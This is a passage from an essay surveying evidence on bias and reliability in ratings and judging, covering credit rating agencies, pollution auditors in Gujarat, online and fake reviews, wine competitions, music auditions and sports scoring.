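For four years, Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds, but borrowers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference to isolate the effect of who pays. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's during those years, and the gap disappeared once S&P also began charging borrowers. S&P raised its ratings only where it had the most to gain from pleasing the borrower, on bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

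The study by Jiang and colleagues is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings got worse. It compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults, so S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. Borrowers may also share more information with an agency they have hired than with an outsider, and that information matters most for riskier borrowers.

Investors have their own interests too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

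### The mortgage ratings

Between 2002 and 2007, the three big agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion a year to over $6 billion, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Most of the increase came from rating complex products, many of them built from home loans.

Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. The AAA tranche got paid first and the bottom one absorbed the first losses. Banks then bought lower-rated tranches from many pools, combined them and divided them into new tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported that about 80% of CDO tranches got AAA ratings even though the CDOs mostly held lower-rated securities.

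Slicing can make safe bonds out of risky ones only if the risky ones are unlikely to fail together. Suppose two bonds each have a 90% chance of paying a dollar and a 10% chance of paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells a senior claim to the first dollar that comes in. If the bonds fail independently, the senior claim fails only 1% of the time. If they always fail together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

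House prices fell across the United States, and the mortgages did fail together. In 2006 Moody's had given AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of one agency's own model to see whether the agencies could have just made an honest mistake about house prices. The AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. Griffin and Tang could find few good reasons for the analysts' adjustments, and the unadjusted model was more accurate than the ratings. The adjustments also tended to be largest where the model allowed only a small AAA tranche, which is where a bank would most have wanted help.

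Still, a 12% difference in size seems too small to explain most of the collapse. The models' assumptions about how mortgages would default probably contributed more.

### Shopping for a rating

A bank that arranges a deal can also choose its judge. Rating shopping works roughly like this:

1. The bank shows a proposed deal to several agencies.
2. Each agency indicates how much of the deal it would rate AAA.
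3. The bank hires the agency, or the two agencies, with the most generous answer.
4. Investors see the published ratings and never learn what the other agencies thought.

When a bank can choose which rating to publish, ratings are inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose the agencies' errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of one notch. If the bank always publishes the higher of two ratings, the published rating will be 0.56 notches too high on average. With three agencies to choose from, it will be 0.85 notches too high. Adding agencies would make an average of their ratings more reliable, but it inflates the published rating further because the bank uses only the highest.

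Agencies that lose business this way may loosen their standards. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compared AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P with those rated by only one. The tranches with two ratings defaulted more often, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If banks had simply been dropping the stricter agency, the tranches with one rating should have done worse. The two agencies often disagreed about the risks in a deal, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. An agency tended to adjust its result upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient, so the second rating was not an independent judgment.

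Moody's managers understood the problem. The company's chief executive complained in a 2007 presentation to the board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", as quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*.

Many lawmakers and regulators had wanted to reform the industry by increasing competition, since Moody's and S&P had long dominated it. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. Ratings from the two older agencies rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency when clients can easily leave. The decline in quality coincided with Fitch's growth and may have had other causes, but it is what one would expect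 if agencies compete for borrowers' business.

### When the investor wants a high rating

Having investors pay for ratings doesn't help if they want inflated ratings too. American life insurers have a reason to want them, since better ratings reduce the capital they must hold. They increasingly buy bonds with private letter ratings, which only the paying party sees. Drexler and Polacek report that life insurers' holdings of these bonds had grown tenfold, to $478 billion, by 2025.

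Among investment-grade bonds that insurers bought from 2020 to 2024, 0.43% of those with private ratings defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of those with public ratings. These rates are rough because only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted in total, and there was no such gap among riskier bonds. Insurers also used private ratings more when they had more to gain from them. After regulators announced a finer scale of capital requirements in 2017, the large insurers whose requirements it would raise most bought more privately rated bonds.

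Investors seem to have priced in the extra risk of privately rated bonds, but capital requirements still depended on the grade. These bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, though part of that gap compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, rather than for inflated ratings. Among bonds with similar yields, those with private ratings were no more likely to default.

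A recent Columbia Business School study also found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette. Insurance regulators' analysts examined 109 securities that had moved to private ratings and found that those ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than their own assessments, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Rating agencies have argued publicly over these figures, and insurers may have moved the very securities that private agencies rated most generously.

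The regulators' national association, the NAIC, has set up a process for challenging a rating that differs from its own analysis by three notches or more. The average rating in its analysts' sample differed by slightly less than that, so it would not be open to challenge.

### Ratings with no default to wait for

Other agencies rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. In an early analysis of five of them, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.61, according to MIT Sloan, whereas credit ratings from Moody's and S&P correlate at above 0.9. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, so pressure from the rated companies is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg 2025) points to the lack of a single measurable outcome. If a credit agency's ratings differ sharply from the others', default rates will eventually show whether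 they were accurate, but no event proves an ESG rating wrong.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, divided the disagreement among six agencies into three parts. Scope is which topics an agency includes, weight is how much each topic counts, and measurement is how the agency scores each topic.

| | Rater A: score out of 10 (weight) | Rater B: score out of 10 (weight) |
|---|---|---|
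| Emissions | 8 (50%) | 8 (32%) |
| Treatment of workers | 6 (50%) | 3 (48%) |
| Lobbying | Not rated | 2 (20%) |
| Overall | 7.0 | 4.4 |

Suppose rater A judges the treatment of workers by staff turnover and rater B judges it by lawsuits. Replacing A's score for workers with B's lowers A's overall rating from 7.0 to 5.5, which is the effect of measurement. Then counting workers one and a half times as much as emissions, as B does, lowers the rating to 5.0. Adding lobbying lowers it to 4.4.

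In the real ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Disagreement about scope and weight can be reasonable, since one investor may care about lobbying and another may not. Two very different scores for how the same company treats its workers are harder to defend. Some of that gap may come from indicators that measure different things, but Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores on specific topics, with a favorable opinion tending to raise them all.

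Regulators could make agencies agree by forcing them to use one method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure, which companies would learn to manipulate. They find that the existing scores are noisy but contain some information, especially about stock returns.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of how to fix a conflict of interest is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that might pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

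On paper, the existing system had good safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly $800. At that price, some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

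Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more.

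Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The clearest sign of cheating was the large number of airborne particle readings just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Rechecked readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but 59% of the rechecked readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut false reports by about 80%.

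Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, which gave only the worst polluters much to fear from better audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of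 the average difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

Because plants got all the changes together, the experiment can't show which part worked. One clue is that auditors under the new system suddenly reported higher readings when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, while those under the old system didn't. But the researchers hadn't randomised the bonuses, so something else could have changed at the same time.

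Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if no one rechecked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still bring them customers if they weren't assigned at random. The argument is plausible, but the trial doesn't show which reform a funder or regulator should choose if they can afford only one.

The trial also didn't last long enough to show whether auditors would eventually start bribing the people who rechecked them. Rechecking was fairly easy because another engineer could measure the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. Nobody can recheck a credit rating that way, although a second opinion from someone with less at stake may help. Duflo and colleagues cite another study by Griffin and Tang, which compared two teams at one credit rating agency. The team that monitored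 CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

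## Online reviews and reputation scores

After a sale on eBay or Amazon, the site asks the buyer for a rating, often from one to five stars, and publishes the average. Later buyers use the average to decide whom to trust, so a seller who cheats one customer risks losing others. Buyers usually have no reason to flatter a seller, unlike a credit rating agency that the borrower pays. Yelp's restaurant ratings, Uber's driver ratings and some public rankings of AI models also depend on ordinary users' judgments.

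Suppose a seller can gain $20 by sending a shoddy item. A bad rating would cost the seller $0.50 of profit on each later sale, and the seller expects 100 more sales. If every cheated buyer complains, cheating costs $50 and isn't worth it. In general, it pays to be honest if

g < r × n × d

where g is the gain from cheating, r is the chance that a cheated buyer reports it, n is the number of later sales and d is the profit lost on each.

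A reputation system depends on honest reports. If only 30% of cheated buyers complain, a seller's expected loss from cheating falls to $15 and cheating becomes profitable. The system also depends on repeated dealing, because a seller who is about to quit has few later sales to protect. Finally, sellers need a lasting identity, because someone who can open a new account leaves the bad ratings behind, unless buyers distrust newcomers enough to make starting again expensive.

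Even an established seller can exploit a good average for a while, because ten one-star ratings added to 1,000 five-star ones lower it only to 4.96. The online labour market studied in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) addresses this by showing the score from the last six months most prominently.

Filippas and colleagues describe the evidence that ratings benefit online markets as overwhelming. One study they cite, by Klein and colleagues (2016), found that after eBay stopped sellers from giving critical buyers bad ratings in return, buyers' ratings became more informative and buyers became more satisfied. This fits the theory that sellers have more to lose from poor service when customers can complain safely. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to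 identify a seller's type, roughly good or bad, more than 95% of the time.

### Stars against laboratory tests

Ratings do much worse at identifying which products perform best in tests. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings with scores from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, smoke alarms and bike helmets. The product with the higher user rating had the better test score only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. User ratings didn't predict resale prices either.

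Many of the averages came from too few ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the difference between the average ratings of two products with 25 ratings each has a standard error of 0.34 stars, so a shopper who picks a product rated 4.4 over one rated 4.2 is mostly responding to noise.

More ratings would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't show how a car seat performs in a crash. Most buyers of smoke alarms learn whether the alarm is easy to install and whether making toast sets it off. They rarely learn how quickly it detects a fire, just as customers on the home-repair site couldn't see the wiring behind the wall.

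*Consumer Reports* scores depend on how much weight the magazine gives each feature, so they aren't ground truth, and someone who mainly wants a comfortable helmet may do better with star ratings. *Star Wars* (2016) responds to critics who thought the study's conclusions were overstated. I find the 57% figure most worrying for safety equipment, where buyers who haven't put the product to the test are least likely to notice the same things as laboratory testers.

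### Random votes and parallel worlds

Online raters can often see the current score before they add their own, so their errors may not be independent. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They gave some comments an arbitrary first vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

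On a site where readers vote on comments, an arbitrary up vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct an arbitrary down vote. But in Lane and colleagues' experiment with grant evaluators, low scores influenced evaluators more than high scores did. Which has more influence may depend on the setting, since the site's readers were inclined to vote comments up anyway.

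A large crowd doesn't necessarily dilute this kind of influence. If copying gives voters' errors a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters provide no more information than ten independent ones.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) showed how far copying can change the final ranking. The researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

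When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose without seeing counts. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who saw no download counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The measure shows what one audience liked without prompting, not which songs were good in some deeper sense. Still, the eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so the differences between their charts can't have come from the music.

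Someone who saw only one world would have found a clear consensus and could easily have invented reasons for it. In the NIH-style grant panels, too, members of each panel came to agree with one another while disagreement between panels grew.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

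### Why everyone gets five stars

Herding changes which sellers or songs rank highest, but ratings can also rise for nearly everyone until they hardly distinguish sellers. Filippas and colleagues studied a labour market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. Between early 2007 and May 2016, the average rating that employers gave rose from 3.74 stars to 4.85, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%.

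Ratings may have risen because freelancers got better, so the researchers looked for other evidence of what employers thought. They trained a model to predict star ratings from the written comments of an early period and applied it to later comments. By 2016, the average rating was 4.86 stars, but the model predicted only 4.25. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the rise to lower standards. If employers also became more generous in their written comments, the true share is higher. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

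The site had also started asking employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave more than four stars in public.

Filippas and colleagues' explanation is that a bad rating harms the freelancer and some of that harm comes back to the employer, as guilt or as an angry complaint. In their model, an employer who got bad work still gives a good rating if

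b ≤ c × Δw

where b is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, Δw is the pay the freelancer would lose, and c is the share of that loss the employer feels.

The table uses values from one of their examples. Half of the freelancers are good and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the other half succeed at 20%. Satisfied employers always rate honestly.

| Dissatisfied employers who rate honestly | Jobs that get a good rating | Chance that a freelancer with a good rating is a good one |
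|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 80% |
| Half | 75% | 60% |
| None | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, a good rating tells an employer nothing. A bad rating would still be informative, but nobody gives one.

Rising scores on a five-star scale also change what each score means. Once most freelancers have a 5, a 4 looks like a warning, so employers who used to give a 4 for decent work feel they should give a 5. The basic model, which has only good and bad ratings, doesn't capture this spiral. Its penalty for a bad rating shrinks as lying spreads, because a good rating is worth less.

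In March 2015, the site began to publish each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after every five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had marked them down. Private scores soon began to rise, while the tone of written comments hardly changed. The gap between the two grew by an average of only about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, but it was still widening. Filippas and colleagues think employers raised their scores mainly to avoid hurting freelancers, since freelancers couldn't identify their critics. Freelancers may also have started asking for good private ratings once these affected their published score.

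Average scores rose in all four other marketplaces for which the researchers obtained data, including one for home rentals. They expect less inflation where the rater never deals with a person, as with products on Amazon, and ratings there are more spread out. The US Army limits inflation in its evaluations by letting senior officers rate no more than half of their subordinates "most qualified". That limit would be harder to enforce on a website, because each buyer rates one seller at a time.

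### Reviews for sale

Some sellers fake their reviews. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to cheat. Restaurants facing more competition received more fake negative reviews. The filter misses some fake reviews and removes some real ones, so 16% is only a rough guide to how common fraud was, but data on businesses that Yelp caught in a sting supported the main results.

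He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed the trade directly. In 2020 they found about 23 Facebook groups a day where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, with an average of 16,000 members each. A typical deal worked like this:

1. The seller posts a picture of the product and asks for reviews.
2. The reviewer finds the product through Amazon's search and buys it at full price, so the review will carry a "Verified Purchase" label.
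3. The reviewer waits about ten days, then posts five stars, preferably with photos.
4. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24.

"The Market for Fake Reviews" (2022) tracked roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had bought reviews. The products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 and fell back within two to four weeks, but the gains in sales lasted longer. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the products' reviews, after an average delay of more than 100 days.

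Sellers might have been advertising more or cutting prices at the same time as they bought reviews, so He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before then missed most of the usual boost, so they served as a comparison group. The other products sold significantly more. This is also good evidence that buyers take ratings into account, which they must do for reputation to discipline anyone.

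Judging by direct costs, cheaply made products have more to gain from fake reviews. This is evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews could be harmless, like advertising, if good sellers gain most from being discovered. In He and colleagues' example, two products both sell for $25. The one that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review, while the one that costs $20 needs 8.1. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products also got a larger share of one-star ratings than before, especially if the products were new, which suggests that many buyers felt deceived.

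Requiring reviewers to make a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't prevent them. One study compared hotel reviews on Expedia, where only customers could post, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. The differences were consistent with manipulation by independent hotels, which had more to gain from it.

### The 2024 rule and AI-written reviews

In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission voted 5–0 to ban the sale and purchase of fake reviews. The rule (FTC, 2024) also bars businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and from suppressing criticism with groundless legal threats. It prohibits certain reviews by company insiders who don't clearly disclose their connection to the business. The rule took effect on 21 October 2024 (Morgan Lewis, *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, 2024), and penalties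 can exceed $53,000 per violation (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026).

Enforcement began slowly. The FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025. In April 2026 it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and offering free products for five-star reviews. The company settled. Inside Privacy reports that in May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a local repair business, employed no technicians, and bought positive reviews or wrote them itself. If the allegations are true, its invented local listings also let it avoid the need for a lasting identity.

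The rule covers AI-generated reviews that pretend to come from real customers, but it has no separate requirements for AI (Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024)). The FTC has since become more lenient towards companies that supply the software. In 2024 it banned Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews. It withdrew that order in December 2025, which DLA Piper (2025) describes as exceptionally rare. Mondaq reports that the commission decided its complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A business that posts fake reviews still breaks the rule, regardless of which software wrote them.

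AI probably changes the economics of fake reviews less on Amazon than elsewhere. Most of the cost of a fake review there is refunding the product, so generating the text for free saves the seller little. On sites where anyone can post without buying anything, writing is a larger part of the work, and fluent AI text removes one of the signs that used to expose cheap fakes.

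## Wine, music and judged sports

Most of the studies so far compared one judge with another. Institutions rarely test whether the same expert would give the same verdict twice, partly because a referee who got the same manuscript again would probably remember it. The test is easier with wine, because a competition can pour the same bottle into several unmarked glasses.

### The same bottle three times

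Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a California winery, wondered why wines like his won gold at one competition and did badly at others, according to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*. He persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him test its judges.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

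Two judges can reasonably disagree about a wine if one likes oak and the other doesn't, but a difference in taste can't explain why one judge gives the same bottle both a bronze and a gold. The previous wine may have affected the judge's palate, or the judge may have been getting tired, and neither should affect which medal a wine gets.

Replacing the erratic judges might not help much. Hodgson told *The Guardian* in 2013 that judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next, so some of the best 10% had probably just been lucky.

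In a second study, *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009), Hodgson followed more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those wines also won nothing in at least one other competition. Winning gold at one competition didn't make a wine more likely to win gold at another.

Chance could easily produce that many gold medallists. A wine with a 12% chance of gold at each competition has a 47% chance of winning at least one gold in five competitions (1 − 0.88⁵). The producer can then advertise the gold and leave out the other results, much as a bank shopping for a credit rating publishes only the one it likes.

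Producers probably don't enter their worst wines in several competitions, so these wines may have been fairly similar in quality, which would lower agreement. Similar quality can't explain the State Fair results, where the three samples were identical.

### The luck of the draw at the piano

A pianist can't give exactly the same recital twice, but organisers can randomise the order in which musicians play. In the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, twelve finalists perform over six evenings, and a draw decides who plays when. If the jury ranked them only on ability, the draw shouldn't affect the results.

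*Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) found strong evidence of bias in the rankings of pianists and violinists between 1956 and 1999. Finalists who played on the first evening tended to do worse. One possible reason is that all finalists play a new concerto written for the competition, which the jury may need to hear a few times before it can judge a performance.

In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used this unfairness to test whether a high rank helps a pianist's career. Highly ranked pianists have more success later, but that may be because they are better pianists. The draw can separate the two explanations because it affects rank but is unrelated to ability. Suppose pianists with a lucky draw finish two places higher on average and later make one more recording than the others. If the draw affects their careers only through their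 rank, each place higher adds half a recording on average.

Ginsburgh and van Ours used data from eleven competitions and found that a better rank led to more success, regardless of the pianist's ability. So when a jury's favorites go on to succeed, the ranking itself may be partly responsible, just as papers may attract citations because journal editors chose them. The method assumes that playing late improves a pianist's rank but brings no other advantage, such as a bigger audience or more attention from critics.

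### Behind a screen

Music directors of American orchestras used to choose new players themselves, often from the students of a few teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s most major orchestras opened up their auditions, and many began to hide the musicians behind a screen, at least in the first round. The jury knows each player only by a number. Some orchestras lay a carpet to muffle footsteps. In others, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the footsteps himself.

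Women made up less than 10% of new orchestra players before 1970. From the early 1980s they made up about 35% in Boston and Chicago and about half at the New York Philharmonic. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected old audition records to see how much the screen that hid candidates from the judges had contributed to this increase.

Across all the auditions, women did slightly worse relative to men when there was a screen. But screens may have attracted weaker female candidates, so Goldin and Rouse also looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without one. The table shows how many of them got through each round.

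| Round | Women, no screen | Women, screen | Men, no screen | Men, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 19.3% of 93 | 28.6% of 112 | 22.5% of 187 | 20.2% of 247 |
| Semifinal | 56.8% of 44 | 38.5% of 65 | 29.5% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 |
| Final | 8.7% of 23 | 23.5% of 17 | 13.3% of 15 | 0% of 12 |

Goldin and Rouse wrote that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning a final severalfold. Both claims roughly match the table, where the preliminary rate rises by 48% and the final rate nearly triples. But the comparison for finals is based on six successes, two without a screen and four with one.

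After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other differences, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women by 11 percentage points in those preliminaries and by 33 points in finals. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about −2 to 24 points and −2 to 69 points. Goldin and Rouse call both effects statistically significant, but the effects meet only the looser 10% threshold. They also found that the screen hurt women by 24 points in semifinals, which is significant at the same level, and suggest that juries who could see the players may have been helping women into the final.

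Critics challenged the paper's statistics in 2019. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who objected to "making a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large". *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that the main table contains at least eight tests, and that the only result significant at the usual 5% level is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

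According to The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), Goldin replied that the 50% figure applied only to certain rounds and came from people who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The column also argues, correctly, that noisy data don't prove the screen had no effect. Goldin and Rouse had warned in their abstract about the large standard errors. But the data are too weak to support the figures that politicians and TED speakers confidently cited from the paper.

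Better evidence now comes from France. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024) analysed records of 1,339 performances from after the first round at 13 orchestras. They used a model to compare a woman's odds of getting through a round with a man's, and found that juries who could see the players favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument.

| Share of women among orchestral players of the instrument | With a screen | Without a screen |
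|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times a man's | 0.5 times a man's |
| 75% | 0.5 times a man's | 2.0 times a man's |

In auditions held behind a screen, musicians did better than their competitors if they played an instrument mostly played by the other sex. Parodi and colleagues think that only the most determined students stick with such an instrument, so those who reach an audition tend to be better. This advantage reverses when the jury can see the players.

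The result helps explain why a simple comparison of men and women can miss bias, since a jury may favour women on the flute and men on the trombone. Bias can also favour women in general. In an Australian trial described in Reason, more than 2,000 public-service managers shortlisted fewer women when they couldn't see applicants' sex. A screen removes either kind of bias, so it won't always help the same group. Fang and O’Flaherty (2020) found in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* that blind auditions also led American orchestras to hire more Asian musicians.

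Many French musicians auditioned more than once, so the records also show roughly how repeatable the results were. The intraclass correlation between one musician's results was 33% in first rounds and 4.7% in later rounds. Juries seem to recognise the weakest candidates fairly reliably, but among the rest, success at one audition does little to predict success at the next. Parodi and colleagues attribute this to musicians playing better on some days than others. The juries may vary too, and as with grant proposals, results become harder to repeat once the weakest candidates have gone.

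### Six seconds of silent video

A screen also hides how a musician moves, and the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay argued in *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013) that this matters more than people think. She gave people six-second clips of the top three finalists from ten classical competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Both ordinary listeners and professional musicians did better with silent video than with sound, though most people had expected sound to be the best guide.

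Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) found the same pattern with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips, but not when they changed the clips (*Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*). Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) found it again with violinists, using clips that matched in music and camera angle (*When eyes outvote ears*).

| Experiment | Choice | Chance | Correct with silent video | Correct with sound only |
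|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices | Three finalists | 33% | 52.5% | 25.5% |
| Tsay, professional musicians | Three finalists | 33% | 46.6% | 20.5% |
| Mehr and colleagues, nearly the same clips | Three finalists | 33% | 38.7% | 29.7% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips | Winner or runner-up | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, clearer difference in quality | Winner or someone eliminated earlier | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% |
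| Vogt and colleagues | Three semifinalists | 33% | 50.5% | 35.1% |

Mehr and colleagues counted their second experiment as a failure to replicate because people did no better than chance with silent video. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, disagree because their reanalysis of the data found that people still did significantly better with silent video than with sound. In their own experiment, with classical piano and the Japanese shamisen, sound became more useful relative to sight when the performers differed more in quality. That fits the table, since six seconds of music may contain too little to separate two players who are almost equally good.

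The musicians who scored 20.5% with sound did worse than the roughly 33% expected from guessing, so something in the clips led them to choose losers. With only ten competitions, a few unrepresentative clips could have this effect, however many people were tested. Vogt and colleagues had 104 participants but only four competitions. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* reports a failed replication of Tsay's later experiments with ensembles.

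None of these experiments shows that juries chose the wrong winner. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the verdict of the original jury, which could both see and hear the musicians. Theatrical playing may have swayed the jurors, or musicians who play with more feeling may also move differently. Distinguishing these explanations would require two expert juries to judge the same full performances, one of them from behind a screen.

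### Measurement and taste in sport

Sports federations often split a score into components, which separates measurement from taste. In ski jumping, distance is measured, while five judges mark style. Gymnastics has one score for difficulty and another for execution. Whether a gymnast completed two twists is a question of fact, but the deduction for a wobble depends partly on written rules and partly on the judge's own assessment.

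Figure skating relies more on taste. A technical panel uses video replay to identify each jump and spin, which has a set base value. Nine judges then mark how well the skater performed each one, and separately mark the programme's composition, its presentation and the skating skills. Video replay can't determine how good a composition is. Wine and music also have measurable parts, such as a chemical fault or a wrong note, but competitions mostly include them in one overall judgment.

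To limit the influence of any one judge, skating uses a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose nine judges give these marks for composition:

8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75, 9.00

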